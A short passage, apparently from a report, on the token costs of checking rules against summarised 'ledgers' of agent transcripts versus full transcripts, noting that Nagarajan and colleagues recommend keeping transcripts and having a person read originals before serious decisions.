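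Ledgers are attractive mainly because reusing them takes few tokens. For the office tasks, checking one rule against a transcript takes about 30,000 tokens, so checking a new rule against 10,000 runs would take 300 million. Once the ledgers exist, the same check takes about 21 million. But any fact missing from a ledger will be missing from every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the transcripts too, and having a person read the original before making any decision with serious consequences.
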